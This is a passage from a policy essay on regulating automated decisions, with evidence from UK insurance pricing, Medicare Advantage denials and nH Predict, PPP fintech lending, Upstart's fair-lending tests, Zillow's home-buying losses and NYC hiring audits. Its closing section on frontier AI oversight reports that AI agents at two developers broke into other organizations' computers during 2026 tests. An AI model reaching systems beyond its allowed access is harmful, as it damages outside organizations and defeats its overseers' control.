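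But the plants in those studies also had to report their releases, whereas Colorado's insurers have no comparable number to report. Insurers may also avoid looking for problems that would be expensive to fix, as Coglianese and Lazer warned.

The statute did require the division to report one outcome to lawmakers each year, namely any changes in insurance rates that resulted from the ban. That requirement expired on July 1, 2025, before the state had adopted any test.

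Researchers could still look for an effect by comparing the same insurers' decisions in Colorado and in neighboring states before and after 2023. If an insurer uses one model nationwide and improved it because of Colorado's rules, the comparison would not show the improvement, because customers in every state would benefit. The division could reduce this problem by collecting insurers' approval rates and prices under each version of a model, along with the reasons for each change. The confidentiality clause would allow it to publish the totals.

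## Insurance rules that act on prices and claim decisions

In January 2022 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) went further than requiring governance reports, as Colorado does, and barred home and motor insurers from quoting a renewing customer a higher price than an equivalent new one. Two years later, a US rule changed how private Medicare insurers must decide whether to pay for care. Outsiders can count at least some of the results of both rules.

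### How accurate models overcharged loyal customers

An insurer's claims model estimates what a customer will cost. Before 2022, most British home and motor insurers also identified the customers least likely to switch and factored this into renewal prices. In *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) describe the result as "price walking", in which a customer's price rises a little further above cost each year.

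Suppose two customers each cost an insurer £250 a year in claims and expenses. One compares prices every year and the other rarely does. The insurer is choosing between renewal prices of £300 and £360.

| | Chance of renewing at £300 | Chance of renewing at £360 | Expected profit at £300 | Expected profit at £360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares prices | 80% | 30% | £40 | £33 |
| Rarely compares | 95% | 90% | £47.50 | £99 |

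The insurer earns most by quoting £300 to the first customer and £360 to the second. It can also sell new policies at a loss, because some buyers will stay and pay more later. The FCA estimated that six million customers paid prices with high margins in 2018, according to Oxera's *GI pricing practices market study*.

Validation would not have caught this, because both of the insurer's models could be accurate. Back-testing would only confirm that the second customer was unlikely to leave.

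The new rule still let insurers charge for differences in risk, set their overall price level, and charge new customers more than renewing ones. Separate rules made it easier to cancel automatic renewal and required products to offer fair value. Firms also had to send the FCA regular data and attest whether they complied with the pricing rules.

### What happened to British prices

Chan and colleagues, economists at the FCA, collected roughly a tenth of customers' policies from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, covering January 2019 to March 2024. The table compares average prices before and after the rule took effect.

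| | Home | Motor |
|---|---|---|
| Change in price for new customers | +£46 | +£111 |
| Change in price for renewing customers | About £0 | +£23 |
| Renewing price minus new price, before | £95 | −£21 |
| Renewing price minus new price, after | £49 | −£109 |

The gap between what new and renewing customers paid for home insurance fell by almost half, entirely because new customers paid more. But repair costs rose sharply in these years, so renewing customers still benefited by paying about the same as before. In motor insurance, renewing drivers are on average much safer than new ones, so they were overpaying for their risk when both groups paid similar prices. A wider gap in their favor was the intended result.

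The remaining £49 in home insurance may reflect differences between renewing and new customers in their risk or in what they cost to serve, so it does not prove that firms are breaking the rule. FCA supervisors investigated firms whose data suggested that margins still rose with each renewal. They generally found either technical pricing errors or an acceptable explanation.

The rule was also supposed to lower prices overall, which is harder to test because it covered every insurer at once. So Chan and colleagues compared policies that the rule affected to different degrees. They grouped policies sold by the same underwriter through the same channel and measured how much each group's margin had risen with each year a customer stayed. Groups with steep increases had to change far more in 2022 than groups with none, which hardly had to change. If average prices later rose by 20% in the steep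 groups and 22% in the flat ones, Chan and colleagues would attribute the 2-point difference to the rule.

By this method, the rule lowered motor premiums by an average of £6.63 per policy. Over ten years, that would save customers about £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had predicted savings of £2.5 billion in motor insurance and about £1.7 billion in home insurance, where the researchers found no statistically significant effect. They did not estimate separate effects for new and renewing customers, so the changes in the table are only before-and-after comparisons.

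The method assumes that, without the rule, prices in both kinds of group would have moved together. It can also miss effects on the whole market. An insurer that never raised prices for loyal customers might have charged new ones more once its rivals stopped offering cheap deals. The rule would then have raised prices in the flat groups, and the comparison would overstate the savings. The pandemic, inflation and a broader FCA consumer rule introduced in 2023 also make the savings harder to estimate.

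Side effects were mixed. Average claim payouts stayed stable and coverage limits rose, but drivers had to pay more of each claim themselves. Newer customers left their insurer more often, and long-standing customers left less often. People who used to switch every year for a cheap first-year price probably lost out, as the FCA had expected some would. Large firms reported average initial compliance costs of £6.3 million, less than predicted, while small firms reported £5.0 million, more than twice the prediction. Only nine home insurers and six motor insurers answered the voluntary question about costs, and those with high costs may have been more likely to reply.

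The FCA evaluated its own rule, but an outside academic reviewed the work, and the agency published the disappointing result for home insurance. It did not evaluate the attestation, and in June 2025 it began consulting on dropping it to reduce firms' administrative burden. The price data gave supervisors something to investigate, but there is no evidence that the attestation did.

### Prediction tools and post-hospital care

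Medicare is the US public health program mainly for people over 65. About half of its beneficiaries have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover them. Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve care before the patient receives it.

The stakes are high when a patient needs further care after a hospital stay. In 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 in a rehabilitation hospital and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

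UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, owns naviHealth, a contractor that reviews such requests for several insurers. NaviHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care. An investigation by the news site STAT, cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, reported that managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, which would leave clinicians little room to disagree. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, UnitedHealth's health-services arm, Optum, says the tool helps providers and families plan care and does not decide coverage.

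In October 2024 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all post-hospital care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Axios (2024) notes that the rate rose each year as the company automated its process. All three insurers denied post-hospital care far more often than other kinds of care between 2019 and 2022, according to AHA (2024), the hospitals' trade association.

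The insurers told the subcommittee that humans made every final denial. The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff found signs that employees may have felt pressure to follow the software's recommendations. The timing of the increase fits that explanation, but an insurer trying to cut spending might buy prediction software and tell its staff to be stricter in the same year.

### The 2024 rule and state laws

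Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, such as medical history and the doctor's recommendations. Before an insurer denies coverage for lack of medical necessity, a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 that insurers may use software to help predict a patient's length of stay, but can't end coverage based on the prediction alone.

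Some states have similar laws for other health insurance. Since January 2025 California has required a licensed clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity, and Texas passed limits on automated denials in 2025. Federal law generally overrides state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage, so these laws mostly protect patients with other coverage. To measure their effect, researchers would need to compare denial rates for similar patients before and after the laws took effect, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

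### Denials before and after the rule

The best data come from the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), which examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024, five months after the federal rule took effect. It published the results in June 2026 in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* and a companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. KFF's summary includes the figures for all three types of care.

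| | Skilled nursing facility | Rehabilitation hospital | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 95% | 43% | 36% |

Medicare Advantage insurers deny less than 8% of requests across all types of care. Denial rates for nursing facility requests ranged from 0.4% to 23% among insurers. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers, reports that for-profit plans denied 13% of these requests and nonprofit plans 8%, and that appeals took six days on average.

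A letter from two senators, published in the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, gives the clearest comparison over time. Humana's denial rate for nursing-facility requests more than doubled, from 6.3% in 2022 to 13.5% in June 2024, and the rule took effect in between. This is only one insurer, and the later figure covers a single month. The rate could also have risen because hospitals began sending weaker requests, or the rule might have prevented an even larger increase. But there is no sign here of the improvement the rule was meant to bring.

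Two denial rates in the same sources cover different kinds of care, so the lower, later rate doesn't show an improvement. UnitedHealth denied 12.9% of nursing-facility requests in June 2024. UnitedHealthcare's 22.7% rate for 2022 also includes requests for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where denials are far more common.

Insurers say the 2024 data are out of date because they have since dropped many authorization requirements, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. This spares patients some delay, but it could also raise the denial rate. If an insurer denies 12 of 100 requests and then stops requiring approval for 15 that it always granted, it will deny 12 of 85, or 14%, even though the number of denials hasn't changed.

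### What successful appeals can prove

*Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026) reports that insurers denied about 13,500 of 109,400 requests for nursing facility care. Patients and their providers appealed 2,445 of those denials, and insurers reversed 2,313, or 95%. The senators' letter says that almost all initial denials were later overturned, but that is true only of the appealed denials, so 95% is not the error rate for all denials.

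Assume for now that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. Nobody rechecked the other 11,055 or so. If all of those were right, 2,313 of 13,500 denials were wrong, or 17%. If all of them were wrong, the total was 13,368, or 99%. In general, if patients appeal a share a of denials and a share r of appeals succeed, the error rate is somewhere between

a × r and a × r + (1 − a).

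The same calculation for the other types of care gives the ranges below.

| | Wrong denials, as a share of all denials | Wrong denials per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 17 to 99% | 2 to 12 |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 13 to 82% | 7 to 44 |
| Long-term care hospital | 13 to 77% | 8 to 50 |

On these assumptions, a patient who requested a rehabilitation hospital was more than three times as likely as one who requested a nursing facility to receive a denial that the insurer later reversed, although the 95% figure attracted most of the attention. The main reason is that insurers denied more than half of the requests for rehabilitation hospitals, compared with 12% for nursing facilities.

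The ranges are wide because so few people appeal, and those who do may not be typical. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so the denials that go unappealed would be correct more often. But seniors with cognitive decline may struggle to appeal even when their case is strong, as the health-policy researcher Miranda Yaver points out in Connole (2026), *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*.

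The insurers' trade association, AHIP, replies that appeals often succeed because the doctor's office sends documents that were missing from the original request. In that case the first decision may have been reasonable given what the insurer knew. If 60% of the nursing-facility reversals happened for this reason, only 925 would be proven mistakes, and the range would become 7 to 89%. If all of them did, the lower limit would be zero. AHIP didn't say what percentage of reversals happened this way, although its members know what arrived with each appeal. Yaver suggests requiring insurers to record a reason for every reversal.

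Another possible explanation, according to KFF, is that insurers may reverse denials they still think were right. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's public quality rating. UnitedHealth received 42% of the nursing-facility appeals and reversed 99.7% of those denials, upholding about three out of roughly 1,030. That looks more like a policy of granting appeals than a fresh judgment of each case, though it doesn't show whether the original denials were sound. The other insurers together still reversed about 91%.

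Missing documents are relevant to whether a reviewer made a mistake, but they matter less to a patient who was entitled to the care and spent six extra days in the hospital. According to Healthcare Dive, the inspector general's staff acknowledged that they cannot tell from their data which denials were inappropriate.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

NaviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. Appeals cannot show how often an algorithm is wrong, because most denials are never appealed. LeadingAge nevertheless treated the 97% as the error rate of the company's algorithm, and Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, mentions online posts about an AI with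 a "90% error rate".

They also can't show that the software caused the denials. NaviHealth denied 68% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals and 73% for long-term care hospitals, again more than others, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. But the evidence before the court in the nH Predict case indicates that naviHealth does not use the tool for either type of request. Something else must explain those rates, such as naviHealth's instructions to staff or the mix of patients it reviews.

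Patients and their families filed the case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, in Minnesota in November 2023. The judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs argue that the company broke this promise by using nH Predict.

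*Order* (2026), issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, how its internal AI board oversaw the tool, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's source code, rules or data. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

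The two sides were still arguing about possible damages in August. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say customers overpaid for their plans. UnitedHealth wants to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally protects prices that a company has filed with a regulator. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to approve a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Even a verdict may not reveal how accurate nH Predict is, because UnitedHealth could have kept or broken its promise with either an accurate tool or a poor one.

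### Why the British rule was easier to check

There is much better evidence that the British rule changed decisions. Researchers found in millions of policies that prices moved in the intended direction in both markets. The evidence that customers paid less overall is weaker and comes only from the motor market.

A supervisor can check compliance with the British rule by entering the same person into an insurer's system as a new customer and as a renewing one, and seeing whether the renewal price is higher. Compliance with the Medicare rule depends on whether a reviewer really considered the patient's circumstances. A signed statement doesn't show this, because a physician can sign it after spending an hour on the case or after approving the software's recommendation in a minute.

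Medicare could not simply copy the British approach, because two patients with the same diagnosis may need different care. A cap on denials would be easy to enforce, but it would force insurers to approve some unnecessary stays. In 2018, the inspector general estimated that Medicare had paid $5.7 billion for rehabilitation stays that were not reasonable and necessary.

CMS began a pilot this year to collect data by plan and type of care, and expects to require such data from 2027. KFF thinks the data won't be available for several years. They will make it easier to compare insurers but won't show which denials were wrong. For that, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of denials, including ones nobody appealed. They could judge each case first on the documents the insurer had at the time, then again with any that arrived later, which would also test AHIP's explanation.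 A sample of 400 unappealed denials would be enough to estimate their error rate to within about 5 percentage points. The inspector general plans to review a sample of case files.

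## Automated decisions under lighter rules: online lenders, home buying and hiring

Banks and insurers under strict rules still make serious mistakes with their models, but judging the rules requires comparing these firms with lightly regulated ones. A fair test would give both kinds of firm the same task. The US government accidentally came close to this in 2020, when it paid banks and online lenders to make the same emergency loans.

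### Suspicious pandemic loans

The Paycheck Protection Program approved about $800 billion of loans to small businesses between April 2020 and May 2021. Private lenders took the applications and largely decided whom to serve first. A business could borrow 2.5 times its monthly payroll and did not have to repay the loan if it spent at least 60% of the money on wages and the rest on costs such as rent. The government guaranteed every loan in full, so lenders lost nothing when a borrower defaulted.

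Online lenders, often called fintechs, took part alongside banks. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, compared the loan records with other data and looked mainly for four warning signs:

- The business was missing from official registers.
- Several businesses at one home address had loans.
- The loan implied unusually high pay per employee.
- The business had reported a very different number of jobs to another government program.

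The check on pay works because loan size depended on payroll. A $20,000 loan to a business with one employee implies pay of $8,000 a month, or $96,000 a year, which would be odd for a hairdresser in a town where hairdressers earn $35,000.

*Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that about 12% of PPP loans, worth $64 billion, had at least one warning sign. Among fintech loans the share was 23%, and since the 12% includes these loans, the share at other lenders must have been lower. Griffin and colleagues found four times as much suspicious lending by fintechs in 2021 as at the start of the program. American Banker's *Fintechs found to be much likelier to OK suspicious PPP loans*, which covered an earlier draft, reported a rise from about 10% of fintech loans to more than 40%.

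A warning sign does not prove fraud, since two honest businesses can share a house. Fintechs also made smaller loans than banks, so they probably served more people who worked from home. But the suspicious loans clustered at certain fintechs. If differences in customers explained the whole gap, fintechs with similar customers should have had similar rates of suspicious loans. Dishonest borrowers may also have looked for the least careful lender. If so, that lender's rate overstates how much fraud it added to the program, because some of those borrowers would have found a loan elsewhere.

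Lenders had little reason to be careful. Under the original fee schedule, they earned 5% on loans of up to $350,000, so a $15,000 loan brought in $750. If the borrower had committed fraud, the lender might have to return the fee, but the guarantee still covered the loan. The rules required lenders to collect the borrower's certifications, check payroll documents and follow basic anti-money-laundering procedures. The Cato Institute's *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure?* blames this design for much of the fraud, and notes that Blueacorn, one of the criticized fintechs, was created specifically to facilitate these loans. Kruger similarly argues that the government should not use a middleman who has no exposure to fraud.

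Banks worked under the same guarantee and fees, so the program's design alone cannot explain why they had fewer suspicious loans. Bank supervision may have helped, but banks also favored existing customers, whose accounts they could already see, and expected to stay in business after the program ended. The study does not separate these explanations.

### Lending to Black-owned businesses

Fintechs look fairer than banks in the same program. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) estimated business owners' race from their names and locations. They found that 26.5% of fintechs' loans went to Black-owned businesses, compared with 6.2% at the four largest banks and 3.3% at small banks, which relied most on manual processing. Fintechs made 17.4% of all the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned businesses.

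Much of this gap arose because Black-owned businesses tended to need smaller loans and to be in areas with fewer bank branches. A small loan earns a small fee, which may not cover an hour or two of a loan officer's time but can easily cover the cost of running software. The table shows how much more or less likely Black-owned businesses were than other businesses to borrow from each type of lender.

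| | Before adjustment | After adjusting for loan size, location, industry and other characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Fintech | 40 points more likely | 12.1 points more likely |
| Small bank | 31 points less likely | 8.2 points less likely |

Howell and colleagues used about 280,000 completed applications from Lendio, an online marketplace, to test whether lenders treated similar applicants differently. Lendio sent each application to a bank or a fintech almost at random, and applicants could not choose which. Banks were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lend to Black-owned businesses than to others, while fintechs were equally likely to lend to both. Black-owned businesses whose applications went to a bank were also 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan from any lender.

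Partway through the program, some small banks hired a software company to automate their loan processing. Before the change, 4.4% of their loans went to Black-owned businesses. That share rose by 6 percentage points relative to comparable banks that did not automate, or by 4.3 points after adjusting for the businesses' characteristics. The effect was larger in areas with more racial hostility, as measured by racist internet searches, bias tests and housing segregation. Since a default cost the lender nothing, credit risk could not justify treating Black owners differently. Howell and colleagues concluded that part of the gap was probably due to racial prejudice, which employees had fewer chances to act on when software did the processing.

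The two studies do not contradict each other, because a lender that approved every application would have no racial gap and would catch no fraud. Howell and colleagues found no evidence that differences in fraud explained their results. Their main sample ends in February 2021, before the final months of the program, but their results were similar when they included those months. Both teams had commercial ties to the subject. Griffin also ran a firm that investigates financial fraud, according to Griffin's testimony to Congress (2022). One of Howell's co-authors worked for Ocrolus, which analyzes financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data.

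Neither study isolates the effect of regulation. The banks that automated kept the same supervisors, so their lending improved because of software, not lighter rules. The fintech category also includes some chartered banks, such as Celtic Bank, which issued the loans that the payments company Square offered. The fraud results are not a safe guide to ordinary lending, where a careless lender loses its own money.

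### Upstart and its outside testers

Upstart uses a model to predict whether loan applicants will default or repay early, drawing on unusual data such as education. Banks and investors fund the loans, which can lose money like any ordinary loan. In December 2020, Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model and publish the results. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, had questioned the use of education data, as had several senators. No regulator ordered the tests, whereas the student lender Earnest accepted testing in a settlement with a state.

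Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) mainly used the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approves 34% of Black applicants and 40% of white ones, the ratio is 0.85. A ratio below 0.90 triggered a search for a fairer model if the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. Only the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90. Gaps in interest rates were too small to trigger a search, and Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single variable stood in for race or sex.

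A low ratio does not by itself mean that a lender broke the law, and Relman Colfax had often found low ratios in other lenders' models. Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of racial inequity, National Mortgage News reported in *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

The testers trained many alternative models and focused on two, called Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares each with the model Upstart was using.

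| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score (higher is worse) | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, at least 0.90 |

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, which predicted defaults about as well as Upstart's model. But Upstart had replaced that model before the tests were complete, so Relman Colfax recommended a method for choosing future models. Upstart rejected a key part of that method.

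Relman Colfax and Upstart disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. Suppose analysts test Upstart's model on five batches of loans and get error scores of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The average is 100, with a standard error of about 7, so a similar set of batches could easily have produced an average of 105. A fairer alternative scores 85, 95, 105, 115 and 125 on the same batches. Relman Colfax would accept the alternative because its average of 105 is within the normal range for the original. Upstart would compare the models batch by batch and reject the alternative because it was 5 points worse every time.

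Upstart's method is better for identifying the more accurate model, but a real difference in accuracy can be too small to matter. In one experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the years used for training, but only 0.4 points worse on loans made in early 2019. That result is tentative because the testers used some later data to design the fairer model.

Another weakness of Relman Colfax's limit is that the amount of accuracy a lender must give up would depend on how many tests it ran, which has nothing to do with what the errors cost. The standard error was 10 points with five batches and would have been about 5 with fifteen. The profit estimates are more relevant, although they were calculated as if Upstart's model were perfectly accurate, which makes any alternative look worse.

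Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), says Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. Upstart now tests for disparities before every model update and searches for alternatives when the ratio is below 0.90. It had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores before the testing began. But the testers warned that a lender that requires a fairer model to be equally accurate will rarely if ever adopt one, and that its tests may then become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that the recommended approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably and that its own approach could substantially reduce approval gaps. The testers did not verify this, so the public doesn't know whether three years of testing led to more loans for Black applicants.

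Even so, Upstart's voluntary testing gave outsiders far more information than the confidential reports that Colorado requires from insurers. Few companies are likely to volunteer for the same testing, and the legal pressure behind it has weakened because the CFPB's 2026 rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

### Zillow's home-buying losses

Unlike Upstart, whose partners bear the loss when its forecasts are wrong, the property website Zillow bore its own losses. In 2018 it began buying homes directly from their owners, planning to make light repairs and resell the homes within a few months. To set its offer, it used algorithms to forecast the resale price, then subtracted its expected costs and profit.

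A company that buys homes to resell at a thin margin needs very accurate forecasts. Suppose Zillow forecasts that a house will sell for $400,000. It expects to spend $30,000 on repairs, upkeep and selling, and wants a profit of $10,000, so it offers $360,000. If the house sells for 5% less than the forecast, Zillow receives $380,000 and loses $10,000.

Zillow can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average, because owners choose whether to sell. If two houses look identical to the algorithm but one is worth $380,000 and the other $420,000, Zillow offers both owners $360,000. The owner of the better house, which may have a view or a new kitchen that the data do not include, is more likely to refuse. Zillow therefore ends up with more of the houses it has overvalued.

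House prices rose very fast in early 2021, then more slowly. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, so it held thousands of homes when it realized many would sell for less than it had paid. It stopped signing new purchase contracts in October. On November 2 it announced that it would close the business, write down the value of its homes by $304 million and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its home-buying division lost about $881 million that year.

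Zillow's case looks like a good argument for leaving some models to the market. The company closed its home-buying business within a few months of buying at a record pace, and taxpayers didn't have to rescue it. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, had breached its interest-rate risk limit on and off for years before examiners issued a formal finding on it. A supervisor worried about Zillow's forecasts would probably have asked for better documentation first.

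But losses don't always stop a firm so quickly. Opendoor, Zillow's largest rival in this business, kept buying homes and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022. JPMorgan and Knight Capital also risked their own money but did not find their errors in time. Zillow could have limited its losses by buying fewer homes until it had compared more forecasts with actual sales, which is roughly what a good validator would have advised.

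Regulation also played a small part in the quick end of Zillow's home-buying business. US accounting rules require a company to write down goods it expects to sell for less than they cost, and a listed company has to publish its results every quarter. Without those rules, Zillow's managers could have waited longer for prices to recover.

The argument is strongest where the firm using the model loses money when the model is wrong. When Zillow offered too much for a house, it took the loss and the homeowner gained. But an employer that wrongly rejects a candidate usually doesn't find out.

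### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and sex bias, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from each group or scores them above the median. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. The US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law treat a lower ratio as a reason to suspect discrimination.

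Unlike Colorado, which makes insurers report on governance without prescribing a test, New York City prescribes a test for employers but sets no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law, though it would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue under other discrimination laws. The fine for not complying is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that publishing a bad audit is riskier than withholding it.

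Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can be used to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore use the same software, but only the one that gives the score more weight needs an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each. Only 18 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because they may not have used automated hiring tools or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up e-mail, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null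 compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell an employer that broke the law from one that had nothing to report.

Nearly all of the 386 impact ratios in those audits were above 0.8. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them, so the high ratios could reflect either fair tools or selective publication.

A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because each audit reports many ratios. If an audit has 14 independent ratios, each with a 5% chance of being below 0.8, there is a 51% chance that at least one will be.

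The audits were often too incomplete to show whether a tool was fair. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 women and half of all men, so the ratio of their selection rates is 1. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women whom the tool rejected, it selected only 50 of 150 women, and the ratio is 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues made the same extreme assumption for each group in turn and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes as the others. Some audits did not use real applicants, and at least one used scores from a random-number generator.

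The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. It testified that it had not received many complaints and was taking an "education-first approach". But candidates can hardly complain about being rejected by software if they don't know it happened.

In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's summary on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement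 Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that in a review of 32 companies the city found one problem and the state's auditors found 17, and that the city had received only two complaints.

The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale also expects the department to enforce its rules more aggressively, because it has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. But that forecast covers all of the department's work, so inspections of hiring tools may not increase much.

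The law did change some employers' behavior. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it still used them, but not for jobs in New York. The added friction moved the activity elsewhere, which may not have helped applicants. No law requires employers to publish the impact ratios of their human recruiters, and in the pandemic loan program, software treated Black applicants more equally than people did.

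### What a fair comparison would need

None of these cases gives a failure rate that can be compared with that of a regulated bank or insurer. The pandemic loans come closest because the product was the same, but the borrowers differed and lenders faced almost no risk of loss. New York's law does not even make it possible to count the employers that use the tools it covers.

The best starting point would be something like Lendio's near-random routing of applications. A marketplace could send similar applicants to closely and lightly regulated lenders, and independent reviewers could then check random samples of approvals and refusals. The reviewers would need one definition of failure for both groups of lenders, and should record how much harm each failure caused. Where random assignment is impossible, researchers could match similar firms, as Hirtle and colleagues did with banks.

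Comparing rates of rare errors takes a lot of data. Suppose one group of firms makes one serious error in every 10,000 decisions and the other makes two. Researchers would need to check about 230,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would expect to find about 23 errors in one group and 46 in the other. Few studies could have people review that many cases, so researchers would have to use outcomes that firms already record, such as defaults, or study more common errors instead.

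Incident databases are a cheaper source of evidence. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms and near misses that relies heavily on news coverage, so comparing its totals by industry would mostly show what journalists write about. The Apple Card complaints attracted worldwide coverage, although New York's investigators found no unlawful discrimination. A lender that quietly refused thousands of qualified applicants might never appear. Each entry also counts once, whether it describes a single bad decision or a fault that affected a million people.

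Strict rules may even make an industry look worse in such a database, because supervisors investigate failures and publish their findings. The public knows about the e-mails Knight ignored because the SEC described them, whereas an unregulated firm could have kept similar e-mails private. The databases still show what kinds of failure to look for. Comparing industries would require every firm to report failures above a set level of harm, along with the number of decisions it made, and someone to check a sample of firms for unreported failures.

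## What this means for frontier AI oversight

Developers of frontier AI now write many of the same kinds of documents as banks, including risk policies, test results and incident reports. The laws requiring these documents are so new that there is little evidence of how well they work. But in 2026, AI agents at two leading US developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into other organizations' computers during tests, and outsiders can compare these events with the companies' earlier documents.

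### What developers must write and who receives it

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). The law took effect in January 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties under it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Most of its duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

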